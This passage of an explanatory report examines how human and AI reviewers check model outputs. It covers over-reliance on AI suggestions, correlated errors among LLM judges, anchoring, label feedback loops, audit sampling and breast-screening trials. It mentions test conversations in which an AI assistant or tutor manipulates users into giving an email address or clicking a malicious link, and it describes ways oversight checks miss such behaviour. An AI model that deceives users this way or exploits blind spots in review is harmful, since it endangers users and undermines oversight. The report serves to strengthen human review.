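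The AI's confidence scores were least useful on conversations that might involve deception, which are especially relevant to oversight. The AI judged about 77% of these conversations correctly, but its confidence was about as high when it was wrong as when it was right. Xu and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Every method of calculating the AI's confidence scored about 0.5 on these conversations.

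Calibrating a model's confidence scores does not ensure that software can use them to choose which answers a person should check. Scores are well calibrated if answers given with 77% confidence are right 77% of the time. A model that is right 77% of the time and gives every answer 77% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but software can't use its scores to choose between answers because they are all the same.

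People and the AI also seemed to notice different kinds of deception. In one set of conversations, people caught an assistant that was steering a chat to get a researcher's email address, while the AI caught suspicious links presented as educational material. Xu and colleagues suggest sending social manipulation to people and technical threats to AI. The software would then need some sign of which kind of threat a conversation contained before anyone had found it. The pattern is also based on few cases, because the test included only 60 conversations from that set.

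### Two suggestions, or smaller questions

Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of help on 122 questions on which the AI had especially low confidence. In one version, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points when the AI's own answer was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, 61% of people's answers still followed one of its suggestions.

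Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. It does not meet Jain and colleagues' stricter definition, because people were on average no less accurate on questions the AI got wrong than they were alone. The suggestions did mislead people on some questions. On 15 of the 191 questions in the larger set from which these 122 came, both suggestions were wrong, and the unaided majority was right but the assisted majority was wrong. On another 18, the assisted majority was right even though both suggestions were wrong. People also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

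In the other version, the AI broke each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, left the rest to people and then combined the answers. This worked fairly well for questions that required looking up several separate facts, but it gave the wrong result for all 17 conversations that might involve deception. In one of them, an AI tutor discussing gardening with a user tried to get them to click a malicious link. The AI broke this conversation into ten questions about topics such as weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so a person could have answered all ten correctly without considering that possibility.

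### Checking debt cases against the file

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports better results in a setting closer to ordinary office work. A default judgment is a court's decision in favour of one side because the other never responded. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County gets up to 30,000 requests a year for these judgments in debt collection cases, and its staff have about four minutes to check each one.

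The researchers worked with the court to build an assistant based on GPT-4.1. It searches the case file, about 55 pages on average, for evidence on seven legal requirements. For each part of a requirement it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and gives a short explanation with quotes or tables from the file. The reviewer can open the original page with the quoted passage highlighted.

Sixty-six law students trained for 80 minutes, then reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Those who had it were 5.3 points more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement. The table compares both groups with the assistant's own recommendations:

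| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within the legal time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
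| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Assisted students beat the assistant on six of the seven requirements. Averaged over all seven, they were right about 94% of the time, the assistant 93% and unaided students 88%. Most of the improvement over unaided students therefore came from the assistant. The assisted students added about one percentage point to its accuracy, a difference that was not statistically significant.

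Students sometimes relied on the assistant too much, following its wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. But they caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones.

This assistant also displayed verdicts, which caused over-reliance in the DeepMind experiment. Any of three differences could explain the better result here. The assistant was right about 93% of the time, well above the rough break-even point of three in four in the DeepMind experiment. Checking was also easier, because a student could compare a payment date with the highlighted line in the file, whereas a fact-checker often has to decide whether a website is trustworthy and whether another one contradicts it. Finally, the students had legal training.

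The study provides less evidence on how well assisted reviewers catch serious defects, because there were so few. For the requirement that the amount requested match the complaint, students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 defects, while students without it caught 11. For the chain of ownership, each group caught three of six.

The time limit may have exaggerated the difference in missed defects. After ten minutes, the software marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so the unaided students, who were slower, would have missed more defects by running out of time. The time limit cannot explain why assisted students wrongly rejected fewer valid cases, since automatic acceptance would have reduced wrongful rejections among the unaided students too.

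The court's reviewers had less time than the students and may have missed more. In a random sample of 92 cases, the court had rejected none for failing these requirements, although the researchers found six with defects serious enough to rule out a default judgment. An assistant could therefore help court staff more than it helped the students. But staff with four minutes per case might open fewer of the cited pages, and their habits may change after months of using the tool. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court to find out.

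## How lost independence distorts agreement, benchmarks and training data

The law students who checked debt cases were more accurate with an assistant, although they sometimes followed its wrong recommendations. The invented painkiller pipeline shows how both can happen at once. Its filter sends 160 of the day's 200 harmful outputs to the queue. The model suggests the right label for 136 of them and wrongly suggests "harmless" for the other 24.

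Suppose reviewers who see no suggestions catch 80% of the harmful outputs in the queue, whether the model's suggestion would have been right or wrong. Reviewers who see the suggestions catch 95% when the suggestion is right and 50% when it is wrong.

| Harmful outputs | Number | Caught without suggestions | Caught with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the queue, suggestion right | 136 | 109 | 129 |
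| In the queue, suggestion wrong | 24 | 19 | 12 |
| Hidden by the filter | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 128 | 141 |

With suggestions, reviewers catch about 141 of the day's harmful outputs instead of 128, or 71% instead of 64%. But they also miss 12 of the model's 24 errors instead of about 5, so they are a weaker check on the model even though they catch more overall. An operator who looks only at the total would overlook this and keep the suggestions. With or without suggestions, reviewers don't see the 40 outputs that the filter hid. The table leaves out false alarms, which a full comparison would have to count.

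With these rates, a correct suggestion adds 15 percentage points and a wrong one subtracts 30. Suggestions therefore raise the total whenever the model is right about more than two thirds of the harmful outputs in the queue. A better model increases the average gain, even if reviewers still accept half of its mistakes.

Suggestions also change which errors remain. They reduce the number of outputs reviewers miss in the queue from 32 to 19, but raise the share of missed outputs that the model was also wrong about from 15% to 64%.

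### How many reviewers a panel is worth

The operator could ask several people to judge each output and take a majority vote. This helps most when reviewers make their mistakes on different outputs. A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965, for survey samples, gives the effective number of reviewers:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Here *n* is the number of reviewers and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, averaging *n* judgments divides the variance by *n*. Correlation multiplies the remaining variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, which cancels part of the benefit. Five reviewers count as about 3.6 independent ones when *ρ* is 0.1 and about 1.5 when it is 0.6. The effective number of reviewers, *n*_eff, can never exceed 1/*ρ*, so even a thousand reviewers count as fewer than two independent ones when *ρ* is 0.6.

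The correlation has to be between reviewers' errors rather than their answers. Two excellent reviewers give the same answers because both are right, and correlating their answers would count that as dependence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which applies the same correction to repeated answers from one model, avoids this by calculating the correlation separately for items with correct and incorrect responses.

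A shared suggestion creates correlation by itself. Suppose the assisted reviewers in the painkiller pipeline never talk to each other and differ only by chance. They still get the wrong suggestion on the same 24 outputs, and that alone gives their errors a correlation of about 0.25. Five of them count as 2.5. A majority vote would have these results:

| Reviewers voting | Caught without suggestions, of 160 | Caught with suggestions, of 160 | Model's errors caught without suggestions, of 24 | Model's errors caught with suggestions, of 24 |
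|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 141 | 19 | 12 |
| 3 | 143 | 147 | 22 | 12 |
| 5 | 151 | 148 | 23 | 12 |

A single reviewer does better with suggestions, but a panel of five does better without them. Adding assisted reviewers cannot improve on 12 of the 24, because each has an even chance of accepting a wrong suggestion, so the majority does too.

The columns without suggestions are too favourable because they assume that unassisted reviewers' errors are uncorrelated. Some outputs are hard for everybody, which makes reviewers' errors correlated. If that correlation were strong enough, the panel of five unassisted reviewers would lose its lead.

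### Why agreement becomes weak evidence

Research teams often treat agreement between annotators as a sign that the labels are reliable, because people who work separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. This reasoning fails when the annotators have all seen the same suggestion. Five unassisted reviewers with independent errors would all pass the same harmful output about once in 20 days. Five assisted reviewers would do so about three times in four days, almost always on an output that the model had labelled "harmless".

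In the experiment on the New York conversations, all five annotators chose the same label as GPT-4 far more often once they had seen its suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* concludes that researchers can treat such agreement as evidence of reliability only if they have reason to think the model's interpretation is more correct than people's own. That is hard to establish for a subjective task.

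The policy experts in the study by Choi and colleagues also agreed with the model more when they labelled transcripts with suggestions. Their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them.

Model suggestions do not always raise agreement between annotators. In the study by Schulz and colleagues, medical experts who saw suggestions agreed with each other about as well as those who did not (0.66 and 0.63). When annotators labelled 50 texts a second time, those with suggestions were about as consistent with their own earlier labels as those without. Agreement is probably most misleading when the model is good enough that people rarely reject its suggestions, which was not the case in this study.

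### From an accepted suggestion to the next model

An accepted suggestion can affect future models, because operators train and test them on reviewers' recorded verdicts. Operators can also use a verdict as a reward signal, scoring a chatbot's answers with it during training to make some kinds of answer more likely.

Datasets built from corrected AI labels are common in some fields. *State of abdominal CT datasets*, a review of body-scan datasets for training medical AI, found that experts had refined AI-generated labels in 35% of the datasets. Radiologists and other trained people had labelled 60% by hand, and the rest had only AI labels.

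Suppose the 24 outputs that the model got wrong in the painkiller pipeline are all friendly dosage advice. If unassisted reviewers label them, the next model is trained on 19 examples marked "harmful" and 5 marked "harmless", so it has a fair chance of learning the pattern. If assisted reviewers label them, the next model gets 12 of each and can learn nothing about whether such advice is dangerous. The training data also lacks any examples that the old filter never selected.

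The test is distorted too. Suppose the operator compares the old model with a new one that recognises every harmful output, and scores each by how often it matches the recorded labels for the 160 outputs:

| Model | Score against unassisted labels | Score against assisted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, right about 85% | 71% | 88% |
| New model, right about 100% | 80% | 88% |

The unassisted labels contain more mistakes, so both models score below their true accuracy, but the new model still comes out nine points ahead. The two models tie when scored against the assisted labels, even though those labels are more accurate on average, because every error by the old model that a reviewer accepted counts against the new one. If reviewers accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions, the old model would outscore the new one, even though the new one is perfect. People sometimes accept that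 many, as participants did with the emissions figures that required knowledge of accounting rules.

### Which links researchers have measured

Studies have repeatedly found that a model scores higher against labels made with its own suggestions. Besides the inflated parser scores in the study by Berzak and colleagues and the 0.32 rise in GPT-4's average F1, Choi and colleagues found that their model had significantly higher precision and recall against assisted labels.

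Most evidence on the next link, from labels to a newly trained model, comes from experiments without human reviewers. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) planted systematic errors in both the training and test labels. Models appeared to perform well even when up to 25% of the labels were wrong. This confirms that a test cannot reveal errors it shares with the training data, but the errors people make when reviewing suggestions may be less systematic than planted ones.

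*Taurus* (2026) tested AI-produced and AI-reviewed labels for outlining body parts in CT scans. Models trained on these labels fell well short of models trained on human labels when the researchers scored both against human labels. AI review of the training labels clearly helped on one dataset of aortic scans. It made no difference on another, where 13 of the 78 training labels had the wrong orientation and the interface gave the reviewer no way to fix them.

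A judge can also favour models trained on its own output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained small "student" models on each set of answers, then used the three large models to judge the students against one another. In the comparison of GPT-4o and Gemini, a student's win rate was 24% to 28% higher with its own teacher as judge than its average across both judges. The bias was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, so it depends on the pair of models. It was stronger when synthetic data made up more of the training set.

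An experiment on judging faces comes closest to showing a complete feedback loop. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

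A new group of people then did the task with this classifier. For each array, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change theirs. Before working with the classifier, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, they chose "more sad" in 56.3% of their first answers on average, and in 61.4% in the final block. They gave these first answers before seeing the classifier's answer for the same array, so they had picked up its bias. When Glickman and Sharot replaced the classifier with people, the bias did not grow.

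Noise in the labels explains why the classifier exaggerated the bias. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad", it reproduced a bias of 3 percentage points. When they used random labels with the same small bias, it answered "more sad" every time, because that was the only pattern left to learn. Inconsistent human labels slightly biased towards the old model's answers might have a similar effect, although nobody has tested this in a review pipeline. An accurate classifier improved people's judgments.

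People may also keep the bias after they stop using the AI. In three experiments, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had classified images with help from a biased system made more errors without it than people who had never had help.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that repeatedly retraining a model on data that includes its own outputs can make it more useful while amplifying its biases. The amplification stays within limits if the model is consistently calibrated, for example if it gives each answer about as often as that answer occurs in the data instead of always choosing the most likely one. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) predicts that repeated retraining creates a self-reinforcing loop when many people use a system's predictions and follow them closely.

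None of these experiments covers the whole chain in a review pipeline. A direct test would train one model on labels from assisted reviewers and another on labels from unassisted reviewers, then score both against a third, independent set. Beck and colleagues say that errors could pass into the next generation of models, which is a fair reading of the evidence. Reviewers may also correct enough errors to prevent this. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students without expert training corrected so many wrong suggestions about tweets that they seemed fairly resistant to the model's errors. According to the paper, however, they might accept more suggestions as their trust in the model grew.

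### When label errors change a research conclusion

Labels can also mislead people who never train a model. Suppose a researcher compares two groups of 1,000 texts, each with 200 that mention the economy. A model misses 20 of these in the first group and 60 in the second, so it finds 180 and 140. It has labelled 96% of the texts correctly, yet the researcher would report a statistically significant difference between the groups that does not exist.

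In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of model, prompt or settings leads researchers to a wrong conclusion. They call this "LLM hacking", whether or not the researcher intended it. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science data, such as detecting the stance of a tweet or the ideology of a manifesto, and had 18 language models produce 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, once with human labels and once with each model's labels.

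The best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about half. These figures average the error rate for hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference with the rate for those where they did. For GPT-4o the parts were as follows:

| Conclusion from human labels | Conclusion from GPT-4o's labels | How often |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | Significant difference | 26% |
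| Significant difference | No significant difference | 32% |
| Significant difference | Significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% |

Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 40% on average.

High accuracy gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt with an F1 of 0.93 still produced them half the time. The risk was unrelated to how well human annotators agreed on the task, so a team cannot assume that a task is safe because annotators agree on it. Errors were most common for results near the usual threshold of statistical significance, but they also occurred far from it.

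Some of these reversals would happen with any new set of labels, even one made by other people, because a few results are borderline. The study also treats the original human labels as free of error, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

A small set of human labels protected best against false positives. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for a mix of human and model labels without a statistical correction. But small samples miss real differences, and even with 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk was about 20%. Statistical corrections brought false positives down to normal levels but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

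Nobody reviewed the models' labels in this study, so its figures do not apply directly to a pipeline with reviewers. Reviewers would lower the risk if they corrected most errors, but if they accepted nearly everything, the risk would stay about the same and readers might trust the result more because people had checked it. The 100 human labels protect a conclusion only if the annotators did not see the model's answers first.

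### Whether a second AI reviewer restores independence

An operator who cannot afford more people might have another model check the first one's verdicts, but models are also sensitive to earlier verdicts. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt described the text as a revision, gave the attempt number, and included an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average with this information than without it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed 22 percentage points fewer texts and GPT-4.1 passed 14 points fewer.

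The team then used real data from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns comply with the rules. People had sorted 441 cases into three categories, and an older classifier based on Llama 3 had labelled 219 of them correctly. GPT-4.1 judged each of these 219 cases twice, once without a label and once with a wrong label that the researchers had chosen and presented as an earlier verdict. The wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 cases it had judged correctly without the label, it switched to the supplied wrong answer in 17, about one in ten.

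The other 222 cases, which the older classifier had got wrong, are closer to the job of a second reviewer:

| GPT-4.1's verdict on the classifier's errors | Without the earlier label | With the earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the error | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| Gave the same wrong label | 65.8% | 81.5% |

Seeing the earlier verdict halved the number of corrections. The verdict may not have been the only cause, because the prompt that contained it also added an attempt number and rearranged the other details. Telling GPT-4.1 only that the case was a revision did not reduce corrections. A warning to disregard the earlier information removed the average loss of accuracy on the 219 cases but did not help in a separate test of numerical scoring. Leaving out the earlier verdict is simpler than using such a warning, which an operator would have to test on each task.

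Even when GPT-4.1 could not see the older classifier's verdict, it repeated the classifier's mistake in about two thirds of the cases, although the two models came from different companies. The researchers had selected these cases because the classifier got them wrong, so they may have been hard or debatable. If a second model repeated errors at that rate in the painkiller queue, it would catch about 8 of the first model's 24 errors. Unassisted reviewers would catch 19, and reviewers who had seen the suggestions would catch 12.

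Larger panels of models do not add much independent information either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

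Kohli estimated that human panels had roughly twice as many effective votes. The comparison somewhat favours the human panels, because the correct answer was defined as the majority view of 100 human annotators.

A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels product data, 21 AI judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed each individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a judge from a new family added more than another prompt for an existing judge. In Kohli's panel, by contrast, model family made little difference, and the best individual judge did about as well as the panel or better.

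The choice of judges matters more than their number. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models provided only about two effective votes on whether an answer was right. Replacing one or two members of a small panel made its errors more varied and its verdicts slightly more accurate, even though the removed models were among the six most accurate and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. The strongest models had been making the same mistakes. The researchers needed human labels for every item to find these replacements.

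## Ways to preserve and measure independent human judgment

Even choosing a good panel of AI judges requires human labels that no model has influenced. Operators can get these labels in several ways, but most find less harm per hour than reading the queue does, so they are worth the time only if they reveal errors that reading the queue would miss.

### Random review of what the filter left out

To estimate how many harmful outputs the filter missed, the operator of the painkiller pipeline needs people to read a random sample of the 9,500 unflagged outputs.

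Suppose reviewers read 300 outputs from the pile and find nothing harmful. If a share *p* of the pile is harmful, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the pile, or 95 outputs, is harmful. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound at about 3/*n* after *n* clean items.

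A clean sample of this size is weak reassurance. With 40 harmful outputs in the pile, 300 random reads would turn up none of them on more than a quarter of days. Finding one or two makes the bound looser still:

| Harmful outputs found in 300 | Best estimate for all 9,500 | 95% upper bound | Filter's recall at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 95 | 63% |
| 1 | 32 | about 150 | 52% |
| 2 | 63 | about 200 | 44% |

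Lowering the bound to 10 outputs would take about 2,850 clean reads. An operator can collect those in about ten days, as long as neither the filter nor the chatbot changes during that time. These reads take up reviewer time that could go to flagged outputs, where 300 reviews would have covered about 96 harmful outputs, compared with about one in 300 random reviews.

The bounds also assume that the reviewer recognises every harmful output. If reviewers miss 30%, as in Wolfe's experiment, the bound of 95 becomes about 136. Mixing the random outputs, unmarked, into the ordinary queue would probably help, because reviewers would not know which outputs the filter had cleared and would see harmful ones often enough to stay alert.

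Medical screening shows why the audit has to continue after launch. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 past breast scans. Sending radiologists only the scans that an AI rated high-risk could have cut human reading by about 70%, while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The researchers could count those misses because radiologists had originally read the low-risk scans too. Once radiologists stop reading those scans, a programme can count misses only by having them read a few at random or by waiting for the cancers to cause symptoms.

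### Weighting items by their chance of review

An operator may want to read more of the outputs that scored just below the threshold, where misses seem most likely. This is a good use of time as long as every output still has some chance of being reviewed and the software records that chance. Each harmful output that a reader finds then counts as 1/*π* harmful outputs, where *π* is the probability that it was selected.

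Suppose 1,000 of the 9,500 unflagged outputs scored just below the threshold and the other 8,500 scored lower. Reviewers read 200 of the first group (one in five) and 100 of the second (one in 85). They find four harmful outputs in the first group and none in the second. Applying the raw rate of 4 in 300 to all 9,500 outputs gives an estimate of about 127 harmful outputs, but this ignores how heavily reviewers sampled the first group. Each output read in that group represents five, so the weighted estimate is 4 × 5 = 20.

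A single harmful output among the 100 low scorers would have raised that estimate from 20 to 105. Farahat had the same problem with the job postings, where one record read from the largest unflagged group could represent 300 records. Reviewers therefore need to read more of the low-scoring group than its low rate of harm suggests.

Seeing the salaries that Farahat hid could have swayed readers. One person's labels tracked pay about three times as steeply when the salary was visible as when it was hidden, though the evidence for this was not conclusive. Hiding information can also remove evidence that readers need, since deleting whole sentences that mentioned pay would have deleted the evidence of remote work in 6% to 12% of postings.

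### Correcting machine labels with a small sample

Sometimes the operator wants a statistic about all the outputs and already has a model's label for each. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced under that name in 2023, corrects the model's total with a small random sample of human labels:

corrected average = model's average over all items + sample average of (human label − model's label).

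Suppose a model labels 34% of the day's 10,000 outputs as medical advice. People then label 400 random outputs without seeing the model's labels. The model labels 20 outputs as medical that people label as not medical, and the reverse happens with 4. The model has overcounted by 16 in 400, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected share is 30%. The margin of error is about 2.4 points, compared with 4.5 for the 400 human labels alone. The model's labels make the estimate more precise because sampling error now comes only from the disagreements, which are 24 of the 400 outputs.

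The method works only if the people haven't seen the model's labels. If they had, and had accepted half of its mistakes, the disagreements would be 10 and 2, and the corrected share would be 32%, with a margin of 1.7 points. The operator's estimate would look more precise, but its margin would exclude the true 30%.

More machine labels cannot make up for a missing correction. When Farahat drew 200 new samples from the postings and estimated the pay gap from the model's labels alone, none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the right value. The correction worked even though the model's errors were related to pay, because it used the audited differences directly and required no assumptions about why they arose. It is less useful for rare harms, because a sample of 400 outputs from the painkiller pipeline would contain about eight harmful ones, too few to show how the model goes wrong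 on them.

### Judging before seeing the suggestion

None of these audits protects the judgments reviewers make in the queue. One simple protection is to show the suggestion only after the reviewer has recorded an answer. Another is to show only the evidence, without the verdict, which worked for inexperienced raters in the DeepMind experiment.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which push people to think before taking advice. The 199 participants tried to make meals healthier with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Participants followed fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately, but they gave the lowest ratings to the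 designs that helped most.

*WhoSaidIt* describes a recent workflow of this kind at the language-learning company Duolingo. Before there was any model output, one annotator per language labelled short sentences for what they revealed about the speaker, such as age or diet. A senior expert later audited a random sample of labels, checked selected cases where the annotator and the model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

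The model was useful in that second role. Earlier routine annotation had been precise, but for most labels it had found only around half of the examples. For instance, annotators had missed that the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests the speaker is vegetarian. The true omission rate was probably lower, because the team had chosen many of the sentences because the model and the old labels disagreed on them. The team did not try the opposite order, so the project shows that the workflow is practical but not that it gives better labels.

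A recorded first answer stays useful even if the reviewer then changes it. If a reviewer first gives a score of 3, sees a suggestion of 7, and settles on 4.6, a log of both scores preserves the independent judgment and lets the operator calculate that the reviewer gave the suggestion a weight of 0.4.

Yes-or-no labels can also be logged both before and after the reviewer sees the model's label. If a reviewer first clicks "harmful", then sees that the model chose "harmless" and defers to it, the platform may act on the second answer, but an expert can still check the disagreement in the log. The operator can use final answers to decide what to block and first answers to score the model.

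First answers are not perfectly independent, though. Reviewers who know help is coming may click any answer just to get to it. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people's first answers drifted towards the AI's bias as they worked with it. Committing to an answer can also make people too stubborn to take good advice, so it can help to send conflicting answers to a second person, as Berger and colleagues did.

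### Evidence from medical imaging

Breast screening provides the best evidence on the order of judgments because many European programmes already have two radiologists read each scan separately. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, distinguishes three main ways to add AI. The AI can read scans independently, with disagreements sent to a person, mark scans while the radiologist reads them, or decide which scans get less human reading.

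Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, showed some participants the computer's marks as soon as a mammogram appeared and had others search it before seeing the marks. Searching first led to fewer missed cancers overall without increasing false alarms. In another version, participants could choose whether to call up the marks, and few did. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, suggest that early marks can do harm because they capture attention and cover part of the image. When the computer is wrong, people miss more cancers and raise more false alarms.

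Hospitals have since tried independent reading at scale. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, followed 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and any scan that a radiologist or the AI found suspicious went to a meeting where the radiologists could see the AI's marks. Of the 115 cancers detected, the AI alone had flagged 10. It had missed 13 that radiologists found, including four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. If the radiologists had seen the AI's results first, they might have caught some of the 10 sooner, but nobody could have known how many of the 13 they missed because of the AI.

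The extra reader also added work. The meeting covered 2,264 cases instead of 1,403, and 838 women had further tests instead of 689.

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used a similar design for 10,889 women in Scotland. The AI's opinion stayed hidden until the normal double reading was final. Radiologists then took another look at the 1,345 scans that only the AI wanted to follow up. They recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers, on top of 106 from routine reading. Nearly two thirds of these extra reviews took half a minute or less. The radiologists rejected 96% of the AI's flags, most often because earlier scans showed no notable change. Some of those rejections may have been mistakes, and the three-year follow-up that would show this is not yet available.

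Designs other than independent reading also work. In the largest randomised trial, MASAI in Sweden, AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result for 105,934 women.

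| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. The difference in cancers found between screenings was not, but the trial ruled out a rise of more than 20%. An earlier analysis found that the AI cut reading work by 44%. These results are strong evidence that triage and suggestions can improve a real service, even with the risk of anchoring.

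MASAI differed from most review pipelines in two ways. A radiologist still read every scan, so the AI reduced human attention without removing it. Cancers that everyone missed also tended to be found later, however the AI had rated the scan, whereas a chatbot operator seldom learns that a user followed bad advice. The trial tested triage and marks together, so it cannot show whether radiologists would have done even better by searching each scan before seeing the AI's marks.

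People may resist an AI's first opinion more than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong first reading were about twice as high when the first reader was an AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8% versus 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

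### Withholding the suggestion at random

To measure how much suggestions influence reviewers, an operator can hide them for a random share of items, say one in ten. The model still produces and logs a suggestion for these items. If reviewers match the hidden suggestions 80% of the time and the visible ones 90% of the time, showing the suggestions raised agreement by 10 points. Detecting a difference of that size reliably takes about 200 items in each group.

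Software, not the reviewer, has to choose which cases are reviewed without AI. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, radiologists decided for each scan whether to use viewing software with AI support. The list of scans already showed which ones the AI considered normal. Some radiologists read those in the AI viewer and switched to other software for the rest, so the scans read without AI were more suspicious to begin with, and the researchers had to change their analysis. A moderator who could switch suggestions off would probably do so for the hard cases, which would bias the comparison in the same way.

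Another option is to have the same people judge the same cases twice, once with the AI and once without. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) did this with nine readers and 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the least experienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating 63% of the time without the AI and 23% of the time with it. The figures were 60% and 47% for moderately experienced readers, and 63% both times for very experienced ones. With so few readers, the pattern by experience is tentative. Repeat readings suit an experiment better than a live queue, where they would double the work.

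Operators can also track how often reviewers agree with the AI over time. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), a feasibility study, had readers compare chest X-rays with AI output at ten points over three months. It calculated that 18 X-rays per session would be enough to detect a moderate change. Rising agreement could mean that reviewers have stopped checking, that the AI has improved, or that the cases have become easier. Having reviewers judge a random share of cases without seeing the AI's suggestions can help separate these explanations, because better software and easier cases would raise agreement in those cases too.

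Withholding suggestions makes reviewers somewhat less accurate. In the painkiller pipeline, about 32 of every 100 flagged outputs are harmful, and reviewers catch about 28 of those with suggestions and 26 without. Showing the suggestion after the reviewer has answered could recover part of that loss. Comparing reviewers with and without suggestions may also understate the influence of suggestions if reviewers have picked up the model's tendencies, as the medical experts in Schulz's study may have.

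### Planting errors

Hidden suggestions show how far people move towards the model, but the operator needs cases with a known answer to tell whether they were right to move. Airport security has long created such cases with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of real bags and then tells screeners whether they spotted the item.

A review pipeline can plant wrong suggestions in the same way. The operator takes outputs that two people have independently labelled "harmful", attaches the suggestion "harmless" and counts how many reviewers accept it. To test whether reviewers notice omissions, the operator can delete a warning from a good draft. Planted cases also give reviewers practice. In laboratory searches that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people keep finding rare targets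 afterwards.

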